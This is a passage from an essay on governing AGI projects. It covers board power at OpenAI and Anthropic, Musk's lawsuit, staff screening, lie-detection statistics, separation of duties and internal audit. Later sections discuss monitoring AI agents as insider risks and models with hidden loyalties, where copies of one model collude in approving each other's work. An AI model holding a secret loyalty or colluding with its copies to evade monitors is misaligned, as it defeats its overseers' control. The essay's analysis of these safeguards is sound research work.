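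| Adequate | Everyone in command, including every member of the final governing board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board would not object if the technical leaders prepared to erase the disks in case it suddenly decided to release the AI to everyone. |
| Excellent | No local authority is likely to step in and undo the safety measures. |

Yudkowsky had no idea how anyone could work towards the top grade without making things worse. He also insisted on considering directors' actual influence as well as their formal votes. Elon Musk was then one member of OpenAI's board, and in late 2015 he had apparently wanted to publish the code of very powerful AI. Yudkowsky thought that if Musk could sway a majority of the directors, OpenAI did not deserve even the token grade.

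Unlike the five questions, this test can detect an independent, well-informed board that might still approve something disastrous because its members do not understand the danger. But it assesses what leaders believe and barely covers who could remove them, so a board could be graded "adequate" and still answer to nobody. The plan to erase the disks would protect the world from a reckless board, but it would also give the technical leaders a veto that no one could overrule. Yudkowsky also wanted the chief technical leader to have almost unlimited influence within the organisation.

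He relied on good character to prevent abuse. To him, an adequate commitment to the common good meant that everyone in command explicitly supported something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition in the long run. He did not think "a fragile political balance" between humble commanders and less humble ones was good enough, because the first AGI project would have to supervise all later uses of such powerful AI, and its commanders would in effect hold a veto over humanity's future. That much power makes their character important, but it also makes relying on their character risky, since outsiders have no dependable way to tell an altruist from someone pretending to be one.

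### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power over its company than most boards do. A nonprofit controlled the business, the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and no investor had a vote on the board. Microsoft had no say in who ran OpenAI, although it invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

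On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples of what he had concealed. One of the four, Ilya Sutskever, had questioned Altman's motives in the "Honest Thoughts" email of 2017. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

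Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Late on Sunday, the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to run the company. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday night Altman agreed to come back, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

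The directors had the legal right to do what they did. They lost because Microsoft could give the staff everything they needed to carry on elsewhere, including salaries, computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. As Yudkowsky had warned in 2016, a refusal means little if the other side can soon do without you. Many staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

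Musk had apparently called the ability to leave the founders' greatest power. It proved decisive in 2023, but the employees used it to protect their leader from the board. Staff whom an overseer relies on to refuse bad orders may also refuse good ones.

The board made its own position worse by removing a popular leader without preparing a successor, warning its largest investor early enough, or giving the staff evidence they could judge. It had also been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

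The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust and did not find that worries about AI safety led to the dismissal. Directors who halted a launch and showed employees the failed tests might keep more of their staff. A staff revolt would also be a useful safeguard if a board dismissed a chief executive for bad reasons.

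### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company. The foundation controls the company through its right to appoint and remove every director, which OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

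The memorandum also strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to the company's safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is an improvement on 2023, because the committee can stop one product without removing the chief executive. Employees are also less likely to resign over a delayed launch than over the loss of their leader.

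The committee still has to know when to step in. Normally Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group. If the committee hears of a problem after that decision, it has to reverse a launch the company has already planned. Its power over releases also gives it little control over a model the company uses only internally, unless it addresses internal use through the safety procedures.

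Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so removing that board would mean removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considered the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of directors with both roles that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also has a financial interest in the company, and if halting a model cut the company's value by $100 billion, the foundation's stake would fall by $26 billion.

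OpenAI has kept some of the foundation's board members apart from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote there. In 2017, Yudkowsky named Christiano as the only person besides himself whom he had seen attempt deep work on the whole alignment problem, so his appointment partly meets the demand for commanders who understand the problem. But these two well-chosen members are not a majority, and there is no public record of the committee overruling Altman.

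### Musk v. OpenAI

A court might be able to enforce a nonprofit's mission when its own board will not. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company for breach of charitable trust, alleging that they had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose to other uses. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business, and make the defendants return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

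The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyers promised to appeal, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult.

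The time limit for suing was three years, so the case depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. The judge had refused to end the case before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts, according to the Daily Journal.

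Such a rule makes it hard to protect a mission that a company abandons gradually. Early changes may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and the deadline may have passed by the time the pattern is obvious. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. The court never had to decide that, and it remains unclear whether a donor could win such a case in time. Musk also owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers used that conflict of interest against him. An attorney general has no such conflict and can act before a restructuring happens, as California's did in 2025.

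### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gives the power to choose most of its board to a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust should have five members with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of shares that have almost no investment value but let it elect and remove directors. Anthropic explained in 2023 that ordinary shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors but members of the public cannot, so directors have little reason to protect the public from harm. The trust was supposed to create a shareholder who would protect the public.

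Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

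The trustees have stronger rights to information than OpenAI's old board seems to have used. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain major decisions, and they can request any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the anonymous LessWrong member loops (2026), gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one event that requires notice.

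Being notified of a decision does not give the trust the power to veto it. Apart from the one case in which Anthropic's scaling policy requires its approval, the trust has to work mainly through the directors it elects, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can stop company decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to refer a decision about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

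So far, the trust has mainly used its power to fill board seats. Its choices include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's directors a majority. But another director chosen by the trust, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust lost that majority by leaving his seat empty. In early October it was still vacant, which by loops's count left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break a tie.

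Only one of the trust's five original trustees remains, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to offend its managers. Requiring former trustees to wait several years before working there would remove most of that incentive.

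Anthropic adopted new rules when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company created five classes of common stock but offered only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they can choose the three directors the trust does not elect. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, their shares follow the votes of the ordinary shareholders.

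The trust elects the other four of the seven directors, but one of them, the "designated" director, can be put to an employee vote. When the trust nominates this director, or tries to remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let the company's employees decide, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. Without that seat, the trust controls only three of the seven. The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. In a serious dispute between the trust and the founders, the founders' allies might therefore be able to put the decision to the staff. An employee vote is a sensible protection against a trust that has gone wrong, but OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their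 chief executive in 2023, when their shares gave them a financial interest in the outcome.

Shareholders can override the trust altogether. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend its powers. The trustees can agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors before the trust gains its majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can also act without the trustees' consent, and the majority needed grows over time. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when loops examined the company's structure in October, so outsiders could not check the exact threshold.

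If the threshold for overriding the trust is 75% and the founders' new 50.1% of the votes counts towards it, the other shareholders could not override the trust without the founders, because they have only 49.9%. The founders could do it with the support of about half of the other votes. The trust would then be well protected from impatient investors but much less protected from the founders, the people it most needs to supervise.

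Investors also have power that does not depend on votes. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will lose billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company. It may then have to raise more money. Investors can refuse to provide it if the trust delays a profitable model, and the trust has no funds to replace theirs.

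The trust's rules let the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders enforce the trustees' duty if the trustees neglect it. But these parties are the most likely to benefit from a passive trust. Giving an attorney general the same right would help. Much now depends on who the trustees are, and Frazier called choosing them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

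### DeepMind and its parent company

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to get independent governance after it had sold itself to Google in 2014. In May 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, partly because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. One idea was a legal structure used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring. Two years later, Google merged the laboratory with its own AI research team.

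DeepMind had talented researchers and a respected leader, but Google owned it, paid for its work and supplied its computers. If its founders had resigned, they could not have taken the laboratory with them. OpenAI's staff could have left for Microsoft in 2023 because it had offered to hire them, but DeepMind's leaders would have needed another backer willing to spend as much as Google. Founders who want independence should ask for it before a sale, while the buyer still needs their signatures.

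### A single state-run project

Some people would rather have the government run AGI development than trust companies to supervise themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts to consider how the United States could make such a project safer. It takes no position on whether the government should create one. In its scenario, the government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control, possibly by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts.

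Her design centres on a board of technical experts qualified to assess AI risk. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, especially training a new model or giving AI systems wider permissions. The board would make decisions before a dangerous model existed as well as before its release. It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety committee can act that early. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause.

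Hastings-Woodhouse also proposed that technical teams report to the board without being asked. They would do so at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability from a set list, and whenever the project's effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew by a certain factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A 10,000-fold increase would trigger 13, 6 and 5 rounds of tests respectively.

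Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to alert the president quickly to grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve disputes as well as record them, and a representative could argue their case to keep them anonymous. The design also includes internal audit, a team to measure risk, and a division to plan for theft, foreign attack and power grabs inside the project.

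The plan would give the board strong veto powers and access to information. But the executive summary does not say who appoints and removes the board, which is the most important question in a state project. If the president can dismiss its members at will, the board may restrain the engineers but not the president. Congress could reduce this danger by dividing appointments between branches of government and between parties, setting fixed terms, and allowing removal only for misconduct. Even then, the government would control the guards, the electricity and the buildings, and the division that prepares for power grabs would be part of the project that someone was trying to seize.

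The main objection to a single project is that it removes the rivals who would act as a check. Forethought makes this argument about coups, but rivals also matter in less dramatic disputes. They hire people who resign, build models that auditors can compare, and show when a leader's claims about what is possible are false. With only one project, staff who object to its leaders cannot continue their work elsewhere, and secrecy laws may stop them from explaining why they left. That would protect a careful board from the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, but it would also protect a president who had filled the board with friends.

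The race model suggests an argument for centralising: the board could pause without letting a domestic competitor take the lead. Centralising would not stop a foreign competitor from doing so, and Hastings-Woodhouse advises the project to remain willing to abandon the race and turn to diplomacy if it finds that AGI cannot be built safely. Leaders who have been rewarded with money and status for winning may be reluctant to do that.

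Yudkowsky described an ideal global project, with far more computing power than anyone else and at least ten extra years to work on alignment, but called it "unrealistic". He thought any attempt to create it would produce a project answerable to leaders or bodies such as Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin or the UN Security Council. He thought that if such a project aligned an AGI, its likely commanders could create an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on an enormous scale. He also argued that merging a secure project with a less secure one produces a less secure project, and that the same holds for the other dimensions he used to assess projects. A government that combined several companies would therefore need to design a new chain of command, or the weakest existing one could undermine the rest.

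### Features that have worked and features nobody has tried

These cases show that legal authority fails when someone else controls the staff, money or computers. OpenAI's board had legal authority but lost to people who controlled all three, and DeepMind's founders could not get that authority from the company that paid for all their work. A governing body should therefore arrange in advance for a competent successor to the chief executive, enough money to run the project for several months, and direct control over who can use the model's weights. It should also find out what major investors could do with the technology they have already licensed.

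Outsiders have the most influence just before a sale, a merger, a restructuring or a stock market listing, so they should ask for vetoes and rights to information then. California's attorney general, for example, got binding commitments from OpenAI when the company wanted approval for its restructuring. Musk went to court after the changes had happened and never got a ruling on them.

There is much less evidence about newer safeguards. There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's safety committee halting a release against management's wishes, or of Anthropic's trust removing a director over safety. Anthropic has yet to hold the employee vote that could decide its designated seat, and its shareholders have not tried to override the trust. No country has an AGI project run by a board with binding authority. These powers may still influence behaviour, since managers may drop a bad plan if they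 expect a veto, but outsiders could not distinguish this from a governing body that never objects.

A rehearsal could help the governing body find out whether its authority works in practice. The body could choose a model that staff already use internally and order them to suspend it for a day, without asking the chief executive first. It would then learn whether the order reached the people who run the servers, whether they obeyed it, and whether any copies kept running. If the chief executive has to approve the rehearsal, that would show that the body can't give such an order independently.

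## Screening staff and dividing powers inside the team

Even a governing body with real authority depends on staff to carry out its orders, so whoever sets up a project has to consider whom it hires and what any one employee can do alone. Hibbard wanted the teachers of young AI systems to be screened as weapons staff are. The United States has screened weapons staff this way for decades, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

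### How the US military screens nuclear staff

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out rules for screening people who work with nuclear weapons. A certifying official reads each candidate's personnel file, checks the results of a security investigation and interviews the candidate in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and report anything that might affect reliability. Candidates take drug tests, and they must let officials see police, employment and credit records. People in certain command-and-control posts can also face random polygraph (lie detector) tests. Investigators repeat the background check every five years.

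Screening continues after certification. Supervisors watch for changes in behaviour, and everyone in the programme must report problems that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. The certifying official can suspend someone for up to three months and extend this to a year. Removing someone's certification requires a second official's approval, and the person must get the reasons in writing.

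The strictest checks apply to people who have both access to a nuclear weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it. A crane operator who moves weapons needs a lower security clearance than a technician who modifies them, and a cook on the same base needs no certification. In an AI company, an engineer who can alter a training run would be like the technician, and a contractor who replaces faulty servers would be more like the crane operator. The rules also minimize the number of sensitive posts and cover the commanders of units that carry nuclear weapons.

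The programme failed publicly in 2014. According to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, the Air Force was investigating drug use by 11 missileers, the officers responsible for launching nuclear missiles, when it discovered that 34 officers had been cheating on their monthly exams. By NTI's count, 92 missileers eventually lost their certification. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) says 88 came under investigation and ten more cases involved misuse of classified material. Either figure is a large share of the force, because Air Force Global Strike Command reported at the time that 100 people were about 20% of its missile crews. It also reported that 97 of the first 100 people to retake the test passed, so ignorance doesn't explain the cheating very well.

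These officers had all passed the screening, and their colleagues had a duty to report them, but an unrelated drug inquiry exposed the cheating. Reporting by colleagues works badly when many of them take part in the misconduct or tolerate it. An AI team in which everyone shares a password would have the same problem.

The programme has also removed many people who were not traitors. Slate (2014) gives an older figure of about 2,600 people a year, or nearly 4% of the nuclear workforce, for reasons that included drug abuse, negligence and poor health. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 staff would remove about 40 a year. Some units even suspended people for routine dental appointments, and some staff claimed stress to avoid unpleasant duties. A 2024 revision of the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* tried to simplify the process.

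An AI company could copy the interviews, the background checks and the short list of sensitive posts. It would struggle to copy the rest, because a private employer has no military discipline and usually no right to read its employees' medical records.

### Why a good test still flags mostly innocent people

Traitors are so rare that even an accurate test will flag more loyal staff than traitors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions so that an examiner can judge whether the person is lying. In the example, the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if you picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the liar would get the more suspicious score 90% of the time. The council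 thought real screening tests would be less accurate.

The examiner can choose a sensitive setting, which catches most spies, or a strict one, which avoids accusing loyal staff. The last two rows of the table apply the same error rates to a laboratory of 1,000 people with one bad actor.

| Workforce | Setting | Bad actors caught | Bad actors missed | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with 10 spies | Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
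| 10,000 with 10 spies | Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| 1,000 with 1 bad actor | Sensitive | 0.8 on average | 0.2 on average | 160 |
| 1,000 with 1 bad actor | Strict | 0.2 on average | 0.8 on average | 4 |

On the sensitive setting, about 160 innocent people at the laboratory would fail, and each person who failed would have a 1 in 200 chance of being guilty. On the strict setting, the bad actor would pass four times out of five. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of such a test, because an examiner who passed everybody, including the bad actor, would judge 999 out of 1,000 people correctly.

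Even a test that was right 99% of the time about both guilty and innocent people would flag about ten innocent members of the laboratory along with the bad actor. Adding a second, independent test as good as the polygraph in the example would cut the number of innocent suspects from 160 to about 26, but it would also lower the chance of catching the bad actor from 80% to 64%. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine tests but found no serious research on doing so for security screening.

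Lie detection is more useful after a known incident. If a laboratory finds that one of ten people must have leaked a file, the sensitive setting would flag one or two of the nine innocent people and have an 80% chance of flagging the culprit. Anyone flagged would have more than a one in three chance of being guilty, which is enough to justify further investigation but not dismissal.

The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening may deter some people and prompt others to confess, as long as they believe it works. But managers may believe in it too and relax other precautions, and spies may learn to control their reactions. Since 1988, US law has barred most private employers from screening their staff with lie detectors, so this option is mainly open to a state-run project.

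### Whether newer lie detectors do better

Elithrion proposed lie detection as one of three remedies for dishonest AI builders, in the hope that the technology would improve, but it has not improved enough. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on software that looks for lies in written or transcribed statements. The average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and large language models did no better than older methods. If the software were equally accurate for liars and truthful people, it would accuse about 256 innocent people in the laboratory of 1,000 and miss the bad actor about one time in four.

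Even 74.4% may be too high an estimate for this purpose. Only about one report in eight used statements that researchers could fully verify, and about 42% of the reports dealt with fake reviews. Lying in an interview after preparing for it is very different from inventing a hotel review. Accuracy also tends to fall when researchers test a system on material unlike its training data. *DecepGPT* (2026), which analyses video and sound, was right about 88% of the time on courtroom recordings. When its developers trained it on two sets of recordings and tested it on a third, its accuracy averaged 60%.

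Eye-tracking has produced a more impressive result. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) had 20 volunteers steal exam questions from a lecturer's laptop, while 19 others did nothing. Everyone then looked at groups of four pictures, one of which showed a detail of the theft, such as the lecturer's face. Software analysed their eye movements for signs that they recognised it. It classified 37 of the 39 people correctly (94.9%) and flagged no innocent people. A polygraph examiner classified 88.2% correctly, excluding five people whose recordings were unusable.

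But 19 innocent people are too few to establish how often the method produces false accusations. A true rate as high as 15% could plausibly produce none in a group that small, yet it would mean about 150 false accusations in the laboratory. The test also needs details that only the culprit would recognise, so it can help to solve a theft but cannot find someone who is planning one.

Brain scanning looks less promising. *Castles in the Sky?* (2026), a review of two decades of research, concludes that functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain, is unsuitable as a lie detector. Neuroscience News' *Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques* describes an experiment in which people who used mental tricks lowered the accuracy of such a test by about 20%.

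### Known insider cases

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied material from Google's files into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped avoid immediate detection. Ding was also working with technology companies in China. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, so entry records falsely showed Ding at work.

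A second case is still in court. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports the arrest on 9 October of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by 凤凰网. If the allegation is true, tighter controls on files would not have helped, because the target was executives' conversations.

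An insider can also do damage without taking anything. In May 2025, the AI company xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok. After the change, which bypassed xAI's normal review, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

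These cases show the limits of vetting. Ding had legitimate access to much confidential material, and a background check at hiring cannot reveal a plan that someone forms later. The cases don't show how common insider attacks are, since the most successful thieves and saboteurs remain unknown.

### Dividing sensitive actions

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no one can carry it out alone. In a bank, for example, the clerk who requests a large payment cannot also approve it. Unlike screening, this doesn't require the company to know which employee is dishonest.

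Suppose 50 people at an AI company can each copy the weights, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is 4.9%. If 40 of them can only request a copy and the other ten can only approve one, a theft needs a willing person in each group, and the chance of that is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,600. The real chance would be higher, because a thief can mislead an honest approver. Reducing access from 50 people to ten would alone cut the original risk to about 1%.

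*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers tell regulators in confidence how many employees and contractors can query a model, retain access to versions with weaker safety filters, retrain the model or access its weights. It also recommends reporting on approval by several people for sensitive operations, but leaves the details to the company. The table below shows one possible arrangement.

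| Action | Who proposes it | Who approves it | What the system logs | Who reads the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | The engineer who needs the copy | A security officer and a manager from another team | The version, destination, reason and deletion date | Security analysts every day, internal auditors every quarter |
| Starting or changing a training run | The research lead | A safety reviewer and an engineer from another team | The code, data, reward settings and every later change | Safety staff who did not work on the run |
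| Changing a model's instructions | Product or research staff | A reviewer outside their team, plus a safety lead if the change affects what the model refuses | The old and new text, with the author, approver and time | All technical staff, with automatic alerts to the safety team |
| Allocating a large block of computing power | The project manager | The head of infrastructure and a risk officer | The stated purpose, the number of chips and the hours of use | Finance and risk staff, who compare the purpose with the use |

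The software has to enforce the approvals. If a rule requires two people to approve a copy but the server accepts a command from one, the company is still trusting one person. The people whose actions are logged must also be unable to edit the log, so a team outside engineering should hold a second copy of the log.

The computing log helps check the other logs, because a secret training run still uses chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available each week. If approved work accounts for 15 million and idle time and repairs for 1 million, somebody has to explain the other 800,000. Anyone who left a run out of the training log would also have to falsify the computing records, which other people control.

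### Executives and the cost in speed

These controls have to cover executives too, because an approver who reports to the person making the request is not independent. A chief executive who wants a private copy of a model could otherwise tell the head of security to approve it, and few people would refuse the person who sets their pay. Screening is an even weaker check on executives, since founders seldom go through their own company's vetting. Executives should have no personal administrator access, their requests should go through the same system as everyone else's, and any attempt to override a refusal should go automatically to the board. The head of security should also be able to appeal to the board before the chief executive can dismiss them.

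An honest chief executive may reasonably complain about the delay a two-person rule causes. If a training run costs $1 million a day and fails at 3 a.m., waiting two hours for a second approver wastes about $83,000. A company in a close race will be tempted to drop the rule after a few such nights. It can avoid much of the cost by letting any engineer on duty pause a run alone but requiring two people to change and restart it. It can also pay a second approver to be on call.

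Some emergencies need one person to act immediately, for example to shut out a hacker. The system could give that person access that expires after an hour, alert two people in other teams, and require a review the next day. It would also help to track how often teams use emergency access, because a team that uses it every week is effectively working without the rule.

Too many requests can also make approval meaningless. A reviewer who gets 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Companies should therefore require two-person approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or detect, and let staff run ordinary experiments without it. They can test reviewers by occasionally slipping in a request that ought to be rejected.

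### Internal audit

Somebody also has to check that the approvers and log readers are doing their jobs. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should borrow a solution that is common in banking. Internal audit, in this sense, is a team that tests whether a company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. It belongs to an arrangement called the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk as follows:

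| Line | Who this would be in an AI company | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|
| First | Researchers, engineers and product teams, who manage the risks of what they build | Executives |
| Second | Risk, security and compliance staff, who help those teams and challenge them | Executives, often through a chief risk officer |
| Third | Internal auditors, who check everyone else's work | The board, usually through its audit committee |

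Directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they face a severe principal-agent problem. A chief risk officer might tell them that a model is safe enough to release. The head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that judgement, and might report that the method behind it is flawed. Schuett cites OpenAI's board in 2023 as a warning of what can happen when directors think a chief executive is withholding information, though he does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

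Auditors could also examine how a developer tests its models. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have reasons to play down bad results. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results, ask why the company did not run certain tests, and find out whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality. Staff could also bring concerns to the auditors in confidence, which matters most where the law gives staff little protection.

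To check whether two authorised people approved every copy of the weights made last quarter, an auditor could take the server's record of copies and look for the matching approvals, without relying on a list from the security team. If 5% of the copies lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one unapproved copy. If only one copy in 1,000 lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 6%. Sampling can therefore reveal sloppy habits but would probably miss a single theft. Since the copy and approval records are both electronic, the auditor should use software to compare all of them, then investigate the mismatches by hand.

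Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy people and can delay a release by weeks or months, and that senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. He adds that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. When he wrote, there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer, and none of the frontier developers appeared to have an internal audit team.

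The board can reduce the risk of capture by hiring the head of internal audit, setting the audit team's budget and meeting its members without executives present. But an auditor who reports to the board can do little if the directors are loyal to the chief executive. This is one reason Schuett also wants outside auditors and thinks governments will eventually have to regulate developers.

### When AI agents replace colleagues

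Separation of duties depends on several people being involved in the work. As AI agents take over coding, testing and review, one person may be able to propose a change, have one agent write it and have another approve it. The log would show three participants, but only one would be human. An executive who wanted AI workers to be loyal to them personally might no longer need to persuade any engineers to help.

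Colleagues also notice things that are never logged. An engineer may wonder why someone is working on a finished project at midnight, or why a manager has suddenly become interested in the training data. AI agents could watch for some of this and might do it more consistently than people, but whoever writes their instructions can tell them to ignore it. A company should therefore control changes to its internal agents' instructions as tightly as it controls access to the weights.

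Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that companies should treat advanced AI models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). He also wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task.

Each agent would have its own account, with access only to what its current task requires, and would need a person's approval for the actions in the table above. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* adds useful questions for a developer. Can its models increase their own access? How much of their code goes into use without a person reading it? When the developer plants examples of known bad behaviour, what share do its monitors catch?

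A dishonest employee usually works among honest ones, but copies of an AI model share the same training and probably the same faults. If a model has a hidden loyalty and a company runs 10,000 copies of it, all of them may act on that loyalty. Having one copy approve another's work would then add almost no protection. A model from a different developer would be a better reviewer, though two models trained on similar data may still share some weaknesses.

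Models are easier to examine than people in some respects. A company can record everything an agent does and give the same model thousands of fake opportunities to misbehave, which it could hardly do to an employee. But people still have to look at the results, and Anthropic's staff read only a tiny share of the transcripts that its monitors flag. They presumably start with the most worrying ones, so the quality of their review depends heavily on how well the monitors rank the transcripts.

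A company could require a minimum number of people to take part in its most sensitive actions, however much of the work agents can do. For example, two people from different teams might have to understand and approve every major change to a training run. They would need enough time to read the change and enough technical skill to explain it to an auditor without an agent's help. A company that automates most of its research will find it harder to keep such people in practice, so it may have to pay some of them to keep doing work that agents could do faster.

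## Checking a model for purposes its makers have hidden

A project can screen its staff, divide their powers and log every change, and still produce a model with a secret loyalty. Two engineers might approve a batch of training data without realizing what the model will learn from it. An overseer therefore has to examine the model as well as the people who built it.

### Why reading the code is not enough

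Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, so an inspector with enough time can look for a rule that shouldn't be there. An AI model's code contains few such rules. It loads a file of weights and uses them to calculate one piece of text after another, and the same code would run a loyal or disloyal model. Whatever the model learned in training is in the weights, but a person couldn't tell what any of them did by reading them. Reading all the weights in a model with 70 billion of them would also take about 2,200 years at one per second.

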